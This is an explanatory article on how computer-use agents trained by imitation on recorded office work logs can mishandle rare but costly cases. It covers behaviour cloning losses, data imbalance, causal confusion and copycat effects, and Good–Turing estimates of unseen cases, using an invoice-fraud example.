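# Rare but consequential cases in agents that learn from recorded computer work

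## How does an agent learn from recordings of computer work?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse, keyboard or command line. Developers can build one by *imitation learning*, which means training the agent to act as a person acted, from records of that person's behaviour. For office work, the records are *work logs*, which contain screen images or video, clicks, keystrokes and sometimes data about the buttons and fields on the screen. Imitation learning is attractive because much office work follows no written procedure that a programmer could turn into code, but people do it every day on machines that can record them.

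Work logs also have a weakness, which is that they may contain few examples of some cases where mistakes are expensive. Suppose a clerk pays supplier invoices. For nearly all of them, the clerk opens the invoice, checks it against the order, enters the amount and approves the payment. About 1 invoice in 2,000 has bank details that differ from those on file. The supplier may have changed banks, or the invoice may be forged, so the clerk must telephone the supplier to verify the new details before paying. An agent that never made the call would still follow the correct procedure for 99.95% of invoices. If an ordinary slip, such as a wrong cost code, takes five dollars' worth of a colleague's time to correct, and paying a forged invoice loses the company 20,000 dollars, then paying one forged invoice costs as much as 4,000 slips.

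The *head* of a log is the few kinds of case that make up most of it. For the clerk, these are invoices from known suppliers with familiar details. The *tail* is the many kinds that each occur rarely, such as credit notes, invoices in an unusual currency, suppliers that have changed their name, and changed bank details. Mistakes in much of the tail do little harm. If an agent misfiles a credit note, someone will probably notice and correct it at the end of the month. A *rare but consequential case*, such as changed bank details, is a kind of case that is infrequent in the log and causes serious harm when the agent handles it as if it were ordinary.

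### From a screen recording to a training example

Recording needs little equipment. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand changes on a desktop screen, uses a simple recorder. One program captures mouse and keyboard input while a parallel process saves the screen ten times a second. Software then aligns the two streams, places a one-second window around each input event, and keeps the last frame before the window and the first frame after it. In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a recorder that runs in the background on a person's own computer and also saves the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen.

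The raw recording is too dense for training, since a single task can produce thousands of mouse movements and key events. Wang and colleagues wrote rules that reduce these signals to a short sequence of meaningful actions. The rules merge consecutive key presses into one typing action and many small scroll events into one scroll, and they keep mouse movements only as the beginning and end of a click or a drag. Clicks make up between 57% and 64% of the resulting actions in their data, depending on the operating system.

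Next, each action must be paired with the screen that came before it. If the saved frame showed the pointer already resting on the "Approve" button, the network could learn to click wherever the pointer is, without learning anything about invoices. Wang and colleagues therefore find the moment when the mouse began to move towards its target, then search backwards from there for the last frame that looks different. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of these pairs, from the start of a task to its end. The clerk's trajectory for one invoice might contain twenty pairs.

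A trajectory without a stated goal is hard to learn from, because the same screen can call for different actions in different tasks. Paid annotators write down the goal ("pay this invoice"), and a language model may then make a vague description more specific. When nobody set a task, a model has to describe the behaviour afterwards. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, split their recordings into chunks of 60 frames and had a vision-language model, a network that processes images as well as text, write a short caption for each action. They checked the captions against 354 descriptions that two of the authors wrote by hand. Captions based on both the screenshots and the logged clicks and keystrokes won 85.8% of the human comparisons, while captions based on the same screenshots alone won 49.6%. They attribute the difference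 to short bursts of keyboard work, such as a single command in a terminal, which screenshots easily miss.

Many developers also add written reasoning to every step. Annotators rarely explain each click, so Wang and colleagues had a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) reconstruct an explanation from the goal, the earlier steps, the screenshots and the action the person took. The same system compares the screens before and after each action, and training skips the steps it judges wrong or redundant. A model trained on screenshots and actions alone completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of desktop work, so the added reasoning helps. But the language model writes its explanations after the fact. If the clerk telephoned a supplier because of something she remembered from last year, the model would have to guess her reason, and a fluent but wrong guess would look just like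 a correct one in the training data.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to train on these pairs is *behaviour cloning*: the network receives a recorded situation and has to predict the recorded action. Engineers often call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning when they start from an existing model. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Training looks for the policy that minimises

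L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | hᵢ; θ)

Here N is the total number of recorded steps in all the trajectories, and i numbers them. The person took action aᵢ at step i, and hᵢ is everything the policy receives before it must choose: the task description, the earlier screens and actions, and the current screen. The term π(aᵢ | hᵢ; θ) is the probability that the policy π gives to the recorded action, given hᵢ. The network's weights, θ, are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The sign Σᵢ adds up the logarithms over all steps, and dividing by N gives their average. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, the minus sign makes the result a penalty of zero or more.

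If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that step adds a penalty of about 0.11 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training changes the policy's weights in small steps that lower the average penalty. Each recorded step has the same share in that average, 1/N, and the formula has no term for the damage a wrong action would do.

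In most current systems, the network writes its action as a line of text, for example a command to click at certain coordinates, and the probability of the action is the product of the probabilities of the pieces of text in it. When the training data include reconstructed reasoning, the network also learns to write that reasoning before the action. In principle, hᵢ contains the whole history of the task, but images take up a lot of room. By default, Wang and colleagues supply three screenshots and represent older steps as short text. An email that the clerk read ten screens ago may therefore reach the policy only as a line saying that she opened it.

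### Where the recordings come from

Demonstrations by paid annotators are the most controlled source. Wang and colleagues collected AgentNet, a set of 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps, from computers running Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. The work took six months and involved 634 part-time annotators, who were students, workers from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, and staff of four annotation companies. Annotation cost about $20,000, and adding reconstructed reasoning brought the total to about $32,000. Students supplied about 42% of the uploads accepted before final checks.

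The annotators chose their own tasks, working from a list of around 200 popular applications and websites, and could take further ideas from YouTube tutorials. The project asked for tasks of more than 15 steps, rejected those with fewer than five, and graded the rest for clarity, diversity and complexity. The resulting data is varied, but AgentNet shows what people thought worth demonstrating, and an annotator who decides to demonstrate an invoice payment is unlikely to invent a suspicious change of bank details along the way. The privacy rules also tend to keep such cases out. Annotators could inspect everything before they uploaded it, and the project rejected tasks that contained private information, with banking details in its most sensitive class. These are good rules, but they would probably have excluded a real recording of the clerk's awkward invoice.

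Screen video offers far more material, because the internet holds huge numbers of tutorials and screencasts. These videos come without a log of clicks and keys, so developers infer the actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that predicts an action from the screens before and after it. If a menu has opened, for example, the action was probably a click on its title. Developers train the model on recordings that include the true actions, then use it to label the videos.

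In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on more than 600,000 transitions, which they collected with a program that clicked and typed on live web pages. They tested the model on 100 unseen transitions for each of six types of action. It got 91.7% of them fully right, including the position of a click or the text typed, with 95% accuracy for clicks and 86% for typing. They then applied it to 53,125 YouTube tutorials for 69 applications and obtained one trajectory from each video.

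The quality of the inferred labels strongly affected the agent's performance. Song and colleagues used the trajectories to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small agent with openly available weights, and its success rate on a corrected version of OSWorld rose from 27.3% to 31.1%. Training on the same videos with labels from an older method, which got 72.3% of actions right in the same test, lowered the success rate from 27.3% to 23.8%.

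*The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes how Standard Intelligence, a small laboratory in San Francisco, trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings with labels from contractors, then used it to label 11 million hours of video. The company trained FDM-1 on part of that larger collection. FDM-1 predicts the next key press or mouse movement directly from video at 30 frames per second, with no written reasoning in between. Both FDM-1 and the labelling model need context that spans minutes. Copying text, for instance, may change nothing on the screen, and only a later paste shows that it happened.

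In Standard Intelligence's internal tests, the inferred labels gave better results than contractor data on pointing and on handling interface elements, but progress on typing was slower, which the company attributes to noise in the labels. Song and colleagues' model was also weakest on typing. This weakness is serious for invoices, because the account number is typed and a single wrong digit matters. A harder limit is that some actions leave no visual evidence. The documentation for a freely available model of the same type, p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, warns that the model can miss or invent such actions. More video would not solve this, because a screen recording cannot show the clerk picking up the telephone on her desk.

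The remaining source is passive recording, in which software runs in the background while people do their normal work. Meta began recording its US employees' clicks and keystrokes this way, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. It halted the programme in June 2026 after employee data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Published figures on scale come from research. Shaikh and colleagues recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, which gave 1,800 hours of screen time and more than 360,000 captioned actions, though they aimed to predict each user's next action rather than build an agent that does the work.

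Unlike demonstrations and tutorials, passive recordings include whatever work happens, without anyone choosing what to show. If the recorder runs for long enough in the accounts department and nobody filters the log, changed bank details will appear in it about as often as they do in the work, on 1 invoice in 2,000. The log therefore represents the job accurately but contains very few of the cases an agent most needs to learn.

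### Imitation as one ingredient

Few current agents learn from recordings alone. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, August 2026) describes in detail how one recent agent was trained. The developers started with a large Qwen model that had already had general pretraining on text and images. They then trained it on trajectories from people, with reconstructed reasoning, and on demonstrations from other AI models. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, a program inspects the final state of the computer and assigns a reward, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. The developers built about 40,000 tasks with such automatic checks. They repeated the whole cycle several times, and after each round they looked for tasks and applications where the model was still weak and collected new data on them.

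It is hard to say how much each ingredient contributes. In the last round, reinforcement learning raised the score on a held-out set of tasks from 0.734 to 0.770. The model had therefore reached most of that score through pretraining and supervised training, although earlier rounds had already influenced the choice of data. The finished agent completed 86.2% of the tasks on the corrected OSWorld, far more than the small models that Song and colleagues had trained a year earlier. FDM-1 is closer to pure imitation because Standard Intelligence did not build it on a language model.

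In the invoice example, a model with broad pretraining has very likely seen texts about invoice fraud, so it may treat a new account number with suspicion even if no clerk in the log ever did. The agent may therefore handle some cases that are missing from the recordings. But training on the log also makes the agent more likely to copy what the clerks visibly did, and experiments are needed to find out which influence is stronger.

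### Three ways to mishandle the same invoice

Suppose an agent trained on the clerk's log receives an invoice with changed bank details and pays it without calling to confirm them. Different problems with the log could cause this mistake, or the cause could be something else.

*The case was recorded but learned badly.* The log covers 20,000 invoices, about ten of which have changed details. For each of these, the payment software shows a warning, and the clerk makes a phone call and then types the name of the person she spoke to into a verification field. The log contains everything the agent needs, but about ten examples had too little influence on the policy, so the agent approves the payment as it would any other.

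*The case was never recorded.* The log may cover only a few hundred invoices from a period when no supplier changed banks, or a privacy filter may have removed the relevant sessions. The agent then has no example of the right behaviour, so it falls back on its pretraining or on the most similar ordinary case.

*The case was recorded without the deciding cue.* This time there is no warning or verification field. The clerk notices that the account number is new, calls the supplier on her desk phone, hears that the change is genuine, and pays. The log contains a new account number, four minutes of inactivity, and a payment. With a recorder like that of Shaikh and colleagues, which saves screenshots only when the user does something, the four minutes would appear only as a gap between two timestamps. Neither record includes the supplier's answer, which was the reason she paid. A policy that imitates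 this case faithfully will learn to pay when the account number is new.

The three failures look identical from outside because the agent pays without a call each time, but extra training affects them very differently. Giving the ten recorded cases more weight may well help an agent that learned them badly. It can't help with a case that has no records, and if the log lacks the deciding cue, extra weight on those records would reinforce the agent's tendency to pay.

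## Why does training on logs favour frequent behaviour?

Behaviour cloning gives every recorded step equal weight, so frequent behaviour has the most influence on what an agent learns. If a clerk calls the supplier about changed bank details for only ten of 20,000 invoices, those ten supply very few of the recorded steps. The agent may then pay an invoice with changed bank details without calling the supplier.

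### The loss as a sum over behaviours

Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, work out what this average does to uncommon behaviour. They treat a person's demonstrations as a mixture of separate behaviours, each with its own set of situations. A robot's teacher, for example, reaches left when an object lies on the left and right when it lies on the right. Grouping the recorded steps by behaviour turns the training penalty into

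L(θ) = Σₖ ρₖ · Lₖ(θ)

Here k numbers the behaviours, ρₖ is the share of recorded steps that belong to behaviour k, and Lₖ is the average penalty on those steps. The regrouping doesn't change training, but it shows that each behaviour counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. Parekh and colleagues write Lₖ as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the person's. Both versions of Lₖ give the same number for a clerk who always telephones when the details have changed.

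When the choice is between approving an invoice and telephoning first, the logs show a call in 1 case in 2,000, a share of 0.0005. If the policy gives the call a probability of 0.001 when it is needed, it will almost always pay without checking. Each of these cases carries a large penalty of ln 1000, or about 6.9, but together they add only 0.0005 × 6.9, or about 0.0035, to the average. Training could gain as much by raising the probability of the right action on ordinary invoices from 0.990 to 0.9935, a change the accounts department would not notice. If each invoice has twenty recorded steps, this decision is only one of them, and the calls' contribution to the average over all steps falls to about 0.00017.

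The same sum gives a limit on how badly a policy can do at each behaviour. Since no Lₖ can be negative, one behaviour's contribution, ρₖ · Lₖ, cannot exceed the total L. Therefore

Lₖ ≤ L / ρₖ

Parekh and colleagues derive this bound by assuming the worst case, where the policy has learned every behaviour but one perfectly and all the loss comes from that one. Suppose the average loss on the clerk's decisions is 0.01. For ordinary invoices, the bound is also about 0.01, which guarantees that the policy gives the right action a probability of at least about 0.99. For changed bank details, the bound is 0.01 / 0.0005 = 20, which guarantees a probability of only about two in a billion.

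The average loss would have to fall below 0.00035 to guarantee even a typical probability of one half for the telephone call. Few real logs would allow a loss that low, because people click in slightly different places and do things in a different order from day to day. The ordinary prediction penalty includes this variation however well the policy has learned. The divergence excludes it, but a developer cannot calculate the divergence without knowing the clerk's true probabilities.

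The bound is only a maximum, though. A policy with an average loss of 0.01 may have learned the telephone check perfectly and made all its errors elsewhere. The higher bound for uncommon behaviours therefore does not by itself prove that they are difficult to learn accurately in practice, although Parekh and colleagues draw that conclusion from it. The effect of a behaviour's small share of the data depends on what the network can represent and how long it trains.

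### When a policy averages different cases

For one very simple kind of policy, Parekh and colleagues can calculate the effect exactly. A single number s describes the situation, and the action is also a number. The policy draws its action from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on θ · s. Each of the person's behaviours has the same form, centred on θₖ · s. The divergence between two such distributions depends on θ only through the squared distance between their centres, so minimising the loss means minimising

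Σₖ ρₖ · Eₖ[(θₖs − θs)²]

where Eₖ is the average over the steps of behaviour k. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

Σₖ ρₖ · (θ − θₖ) · Eₖ[s²] = 0

Parekh and colleagues then assume that the states are on a scale where s² averages 1 within each behaviour. The shares add up to 1, so the equation becomes

θ = Σₖ ρₖ · θₖ

The learned parameter is the average of the separate behaviours' parameters, weighted by each behaviour's share of the steps (the paper's Proposition 1). Suppose a parameter of −1 moves a robot arm left and +1 moves it right. If 90% of the steps show the arm moving left, the policy learns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so it moves left even when the object lies on the right. If only 1 step in 2,000 shows the arm moving right, the parameter is −0.999.

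The assumption about scale has to hold for each behaviour separately, and scaling the dataset as a whole does not ensure that. If it does not hold, each behaviour's weight is its share multiplied by its own average of s², so a rare behaviour that occurs at large values of s would have more influence than its share suggests.

A more serious limitation is that all behaviours must use the same parameter, so the policy cannot distinguish the two cases. The imbalance in the data only affects which case it handles worse. Balanced data would not help this policy either, because if left and right each had half the data, θ would be 0 and the arm would not move.

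If the policy also receives an input w, which is 1 when the payment software shows a warning and 0 otherwise, it can keep one parameter for invoices with a warning and another for those without. Each parameter affects only its own term in the loss, and multiplying a term by 0.0005 does not change where its minimum is. With enough training, the parameter for warnings would reach exactly the right value, however rare warnings were. A neural network can make this kind of distinction and far more complicated ones, so Proposition 1 does not describe what a large network must do.

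In practice, networks often fall short of this ideal, partly because rare behaviours take longer to learn. In plain gradient descent (the basic method of lowering the loss in small steps), the size of the updates a behaviour causes is proportional to its share of the data. Weights that serve only the telephone check therefore need about 2,000 times as many updates as they would if every invoice required a call. Optimisers that set a separate step size for each weight can reduce this handicap. But developers commonly stop training when the average loss on held-out data levels off, and random variation in that average can easily hide a potential gain of 0.0035.

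The network's capacity also matters. A small network has to reuse the same weights for many kinds of case, so a small improvement on each of 1,999 ordinary invoices can outweigh a large improvement on the one exception.

The bias is also stronger when the cue is subtle. A warning banner changes a large part of the screen, but a new account number may differ from the old one by a few digits in a screenshot full of text. If the network represents the two screens almost identically, the policy has little basis for treating them differently and behaves much more like the policy with one shared parameter.

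Even a large network can choose a common action over the correct one when its input clearly shows which is correct. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that plays computer games by keyboard and mouse and was trained on more than 20,000 hours of play. The agent tended to press keys that were common in the training data, such as W, regardless of the situation. It might also press the space bar to jump when its written instructions assigned jumping to the up arrow. The paper calls this reliance on common keys "behavioral inertia". To counter it, ByteDance randomly changed which key did what during later training and stated the new assignment in the instructions, so that the agent had to read them.

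### When the screen does not show the cue

Capacity and training time stop mattering if two cases look identical to the policy. Perhaps the clerk recognised a suspicious invoice from something a colleague told her, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from the others. The policy must then give both cases the same probabilities, and the training loss is lowest when

π(a) = Σₖ ρₖ · πₖ(a)

Here πₖ(a) is the probability that the person takes action a in case k. This result resembles Proposition 1, with probabilities in place of parameters, but holds for a network of any size. It also fits office software better, because no action lies halfway between approving an invoice and calling a supplier. If 1 invoice in 2,000 leads to a call and nothing on the screen shows which one, the best possible cloned policy gives calling a probability of 0.0005 for every invoice.

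The agent still has to turn that probability into an action. If it always chooses the most likely action, it never calls. If it samples, meaning it picks an action at random according to the probabilities, it calls on about ten of the next 20,000 invoices. About ten of those invoices will need a call, but the expected number that both need one and get one is 0.005. Sampling therefore reproduces how often the clerk calls but not her reason for calling, so the agent would make about ten pointless calls and pay almost every suspicious invoice unchecked.

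Sampling helps more when the screen shows part of the cue. Suppose some invoices arrive in an unfamiliar layout, and the clerk telephones about 30% of those suppliers for reasons that the screen does not show. An agent that always takes the most likely action will call none of them, which exaggerates the imbalance in the log. One that samples will call about 30%, and will catch about 30% of the invoices in that group that need checking.

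But sampling also introduces errors into ordinary work. If the policy gives stray actions a 1% probability at each of twenty steps, only about 82% of sampled trajectories will contain none. Always taking the most likely action would avoid all of them. Developers therefore have a good reason to prefer the most likely action, or to sample from probabilities sharpened towards it, even though this removes some of the uncommon behaviour the policy learned. Neither method takes into account how serious a missed call would be.

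### Scarce demonstrations in a simulated robot

Parekh and colleagues also tested the effect of unequal shares in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm, blocks, a drawer and a sliding door. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block from the left, middle or right of the table. In the other, it had to open the drawer if a light bulb was on and move the sliding door if the bulb was off. An existing expert policy supplied the demonstrations. The new policies learned from two camera views and the positions of the arm's joints and gripper.

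The balanced dataset for lifting had 21 demonstrations for each block position, 63 in total. The one for the bulb task had 15 for each action, 30 in total. The researchers then made one behaviour scarce while keeping the totals fixed. For lifting, they cut one position to 9 demonstrations and raised the other two to 27 each. For the bulb task, they cut one action to 10 and raised the other to 20. They repeated training and testing ten times for each dataset.

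In all five comparisons, the policy succeeded significantly less often at the behaviour that had become scarce. The t statistic, which compares the change in average success with its estimated random error, was between −2.3 and −2.9 for the three block positions, −3.7 for the slider and −6.7 for the drawer. The bulb task is the more informative test of the theory, because the state of the bulb determined exactly which action was correct. The policy still succeeded less often at the scarce behaviour, so the data's proportions influenced these networks even when a visible cue indicated the right action.

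However, cutting the demonstrations from 21 to 9 reduces both the behaviour's share of the data and the number of different examples the policy sees. The researchers then repeated the scarce demonstrations until the shares were equal again. They found no significant difference from the balanced dataset except for blocks on the right, where the policy did worse. This suggests that share accounts for a good part of the drop, although ten runs per dataset might not reveal a modest difference.

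The scarce behaviour made up one in seven demonstrations for lifting and one in three for the bulb task, while changed bank details affect 1 invoice in 2,000. The experiments therefore show that the effect occurs at much milder imbalances than those in an office log, but they don't measure how severe it becomes at the clerk's proportions. A large pretrained model may also need fewer examples than a robot policy that learns from a few dozen demonstrations.

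### Copying the previous action

The same imbalance occurs within a single task, because people usually continue what they are doing. *Game-TARS* records an action every 50 to 100 milliseconds, and over 90% of the recorded actions are the same as the one before. A policy that always repeated the previous action would therefore usually be right without looking at the screen, but it would be wrong whenever the player switched to a different action. The easy repeats dominated the loss in ByteDance's early experiments, so the developers halved the weight of each further repetition. *TaskFrame* (2026), which describes another game agent, also gives extra weight to rare categories of action in part of its training.

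The extent of this problem for office agents depends on the form of the log. FDM-1 predicts input frame by frame, so its data must contain long runs of similar actions. AgentNet merges key presses and scrolls, which removes most literal repetition, but the order of steps remains predictable. The clerk nearly always approves an invoice after entering the amount, and a policy could learn that sequence without using the bank details.

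Researchers call this kind of shortcut *causal confusion*, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the person's action instead of what caused it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, since the driver usually keeps braking for a while. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. A policy trained with the dashboard hidden drives better because it has to learn from the view through the windscreen.

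The invoice software could provide a similar false cue. Suppose the telephone check takes six recorded steps and begins when the clerk opens the supplier's contact page. Once the page is open, the other five steps are easy to predict. A policy that uses the open page as its cue correctly predicts 50 of the 60 steps in the ten recorded checks, missing only the ten in which the clerk opened the page. In use, it would never open the page, so it would never make a check.

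To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and video games. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or failed altogether. In Pong, the extra input lowered the prediction loss but worsened the score. They also reprint results from a driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V, by a different Wang and colleagues. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved prediction there too, but it raised average collisions from 3.38 to 6.49 and interventions from 1.30 to 2.94.

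Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the fault because the history in them is the expert's own. At every step, the agent's input includes what the expert just did, so copying fails only when the expert changes course and works again right after. In use, the history consists of the agent's own actions. If the agent fails to change course once, its next input shows it still on the old course, which makes another failure more likely. The agent's own behaviour therefore creates a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those the agent meets in use.

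In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) identified the previous action as the false cue in many such failures and called this the *copycat problem*. In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes for many steps, then accelerates for many steps after the light turns green. A policy that copies her last action is wrong only once in the recording, when the light changes, but on the road it would keep braking and never move off. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can work out the previous action from its input.

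They looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks. A small network predicted each action from the previous nine, without seeing the robot's situation. In every task, it predicted the cloned policy's actions more accurately than the expert's. For a humanoid robot, the error was about 0.69 on the expert's actions and 0.02 on the clone's. More predictable clones tended to perform worse. One walking robot fell because it kept its knee extended when it should have bent it, and some clones controlling a running robot never started to move.

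Their remedy uses a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation. Training discourages the policy from keeping information about that action unless the next action contains it too. This improved performance across the tasks, but blocking every shortcut is difficult. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a flight policy that copied its last velocity command. When the developers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead, which carries much the same information.

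A policy is especially likely to learn false cues in rare cases because few examples contradict them. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the bowl instead and still succeed in every training case. If all ten suppliers with changed bank details happened to invoice in euros, a policy could likewise learn to call about invoices in euros and ignore the account number. *GABRIL* (2025) addresses this problem by recording where people look and training the policy to attend to the same places. Recording the clerk's gaze could at least show that she looked at the account number before she picked up the telephone.

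### Do current agents still copy?

Newer robot research suggests that copying depends on how the policy produces its actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test with two types of policy. Regression policies, which output a single action, relied too heavily on past actions, as Wen and colleagues had found. Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into an action, depended on their past actions much less than the expert did, yet adding history still lowered their success. Training these policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones made them about three times as successful with long histories.

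A long history can also cause errors without the agent copying anything from it. *BPP* (2026) points out that a longer sequence of images gives a robot policy more irrelevant patterns to learn, even when the input contains no explicit record of past actions. BPP gives the policy only the few earlier frames that matter to the task.

Most current computer-use agents write their actions as text, so neither type of robot policy is a close match. The evidence on agents that work through windows, buttons and menus is mixed. *HiconAgent* (2025) reviews studies in which supervised training with past actions in the input improved performance with little overhead, and adding past screenshots improved it further. History made the driving policy worse, but these improvements suggest that agents using windows, buttons and menus often need more information about what they have already done.

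Agents do get stuck repeating themselves. In *ProBench* (2025), a large vision-language model had to find apartments in New York and filter for three bedrooms, but it kept repeating an action that had no effect. Other agents kept clicking a search box that was already active, because the screen looked almost the same before and after the click. This resembles the copycat problem, in which an agent copies its past actions, but *ProBench* attributes it to agents failing to take their earlier actions into account. *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (2025) reports a similar weakness that grows worse as tasks get longer. The cause affects the remedy, since hiding past actions may help an agent that copies them but would harm one that already overlooks them. Wen and colleagues' test could help distinguish the two causes by comparing how well past actions predict the next one in an agent's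 work and in a person's.

Larger models and datasets may weaken some of these shortcuts. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) report that cloned policies reason better about causes as scale increases. They released more than 8,300 hours of human video game play and the models they trained on it. For the accounts department, a hundred times as many invoices would mean about 1,000 with changed details instead of ten. The wider variety of suppliers, currencies and layouts would make it harder for a policy to succeed with an accidental cue. But these cases would still be 1 in 2,000, so each would count for no more in the average than before.

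## How many records are needed before a rare case appears?

An agent cannot copy how a clerk handles a kind of case that never came up during recording. Recordings can easily miss a rare case, such as changed bank details, by chance.

### The chance of having no example

Suppose a kind of case makes up a fraction p of the work, and each record is an independent draw from that work. One record belongs to some other kind with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all N records do is

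(1 − p)ᴺ

For changed bank details, p is 1/2,000, which gives these figures:

| Invoices in the log | Expected number with changed details | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

At 500 invoices a month, the department would need a year to record 6,000, and one such log in twenty would still have no example of the rare case. For any rare case that occurs in a fraction p of records, about 3/p records bring the chance of having no example down to 5%.

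The agent may need more than one example. If it needs ten, a log of 20,000 invoices will contain too few about 46% of the time, because the number of cases varies from log to log. The department needs about 31,400 invoices for a 95% chance of at least ten. Even one example can be valuable, though. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that the main obstacle to an accurate model is too little data on rare and atypical cases, and that a model may have to memorise individual examples to approach the best possible accuracy. An agent that had memorised one telephone check might repeat it when a similar invoice arrived.

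The formula also assumes that cases arrive independently. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, make the same assumption and acknowledge that it may seem unrealistic for words in a sentence, where each word depends on the ones before it. Invoices can also depend on each other, as when a bank closes and several suppliers change their account details in the same month. If changes always came in groups of five, 6,000 invoices would still contain three changes on average, but the average number of groups would be only 0.6. The chance of seeing no changes would then rise from 5% to about 55%.

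### Many kinds of exception

The tail contains many kinds of exception, and a log can include most of them and still lack some. Suppose there are 100 kinds, each affecting 1 invoice in 10,000 and together making up 1% of the work. In a log of 10,000 invoices, each kind has a 37% chance of being absent, so about 37 will be missing. The probability that the next invoice belongs to one of these missing kinds, called the *missing mass*, is about 37/10,000, or 0.37%. Since only 1% of invoices are exceptions, the agent will have no example for more than a third of the exceptions it meets.

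This calculation uses the true frequency of each kind, which a company rarely knows. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now face it when they decide how many more genomes to sequence in search of new genetic variants. The *Good–Turing estimate* needs only the log itself:

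missing mass ≈ (number of kinds that occurred exactly once) / N

In the example, the chance that a given kind occurs exactly once is N · p · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, again about 37%. About 37 kinds will therefore occur once, so the estimate is 37/10,000, or 0.37%, the same as before.

If one record is removed from the log, its kind will be missing from the rest only if that kind occurred once. The share of records whose kind occurred once therefore shows how often a record would have been new to a log one record shorter. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) state in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that the average of this estimate from N records equals the average missing mass (the probability that the next record is of a new kind) after N − 1 records.

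That relation holds on average, but the estimate from a single log can be misleading. With 100 equally rare kinds, the chance errors largely cancel, and the estimate is typically wrong by about 0.09 percentage points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's mean squared error for the worst-case distribution between 0.608/N and 0.617/N. For 10,000 records, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, twice the missing mass in the example.

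The estimate is least reliable when the company is worried about one particular exception. Suppose changed bank details are the only rare kind and occur in 0.05% of invoices, and the log covers 2,000 invoices. If none of them has changed details, the true missing mass is 0.05% but the estimate is zero. If exactly one does, the true missing mass is zero but the estimate is 0.05%. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 37%, so the estimate is wrong in about three logs out of four, even though it is right on average.

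Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no other estimator can fully avoid such errors. For any estimator and any sample size, there are distributions for which the chance of a sizeable error relative to the true missing mass stays above a fixed level. Their proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though the missing mass in one is 1.4 times that in the other. An estimate depends only on the sample, so it is the same for both.

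Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. No two invoices have the same number, so classifying them by number would make every record its own kind and the estimate 100%. A useful classification groups invoices that need the same handling, which requires already knowing something about the exceptions.

### When some kinds are much rarer than others

Rare kinds are usually harder to cover than they would be if they were all equally frequent. With 100 equally rare kinds, about 6,900 more invoices would halve the missing mass, and 46,000 in total would leave only about one kind unseen. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* notes that datasets for recognising objects and labelling text commonly follow a power law instead, with a few frequent kinds and a very long list of increasingly rare ones. A kind's probability is then proportional to k^(−α), where k is its rank, counting from the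 most common, and α is a number above 1. The closer α is to 1, the larger the share of the work that belongs to rare kinds.

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, derive how quickly the missing mass falls under this law. A kind with probability pₖ appears about N · pₖ times in N records, so the log reaches roughly as far as the rank where N · pₖ equals 1. That rank grows in proportion to N^(1/α). The total probability of all the kinds beyond a rank k is proportional to k^(−(α − 1)). Combining the two gives

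missing mass ∝ N^(−(α − 1)/α)

If α is 2, the exponent is −1/2, so the company needs four times as many records to halve the missing mass. If α is 1.5, it needs eight times as many. At 1.25 the factor is 32, and at 1.1 it is 2,048.

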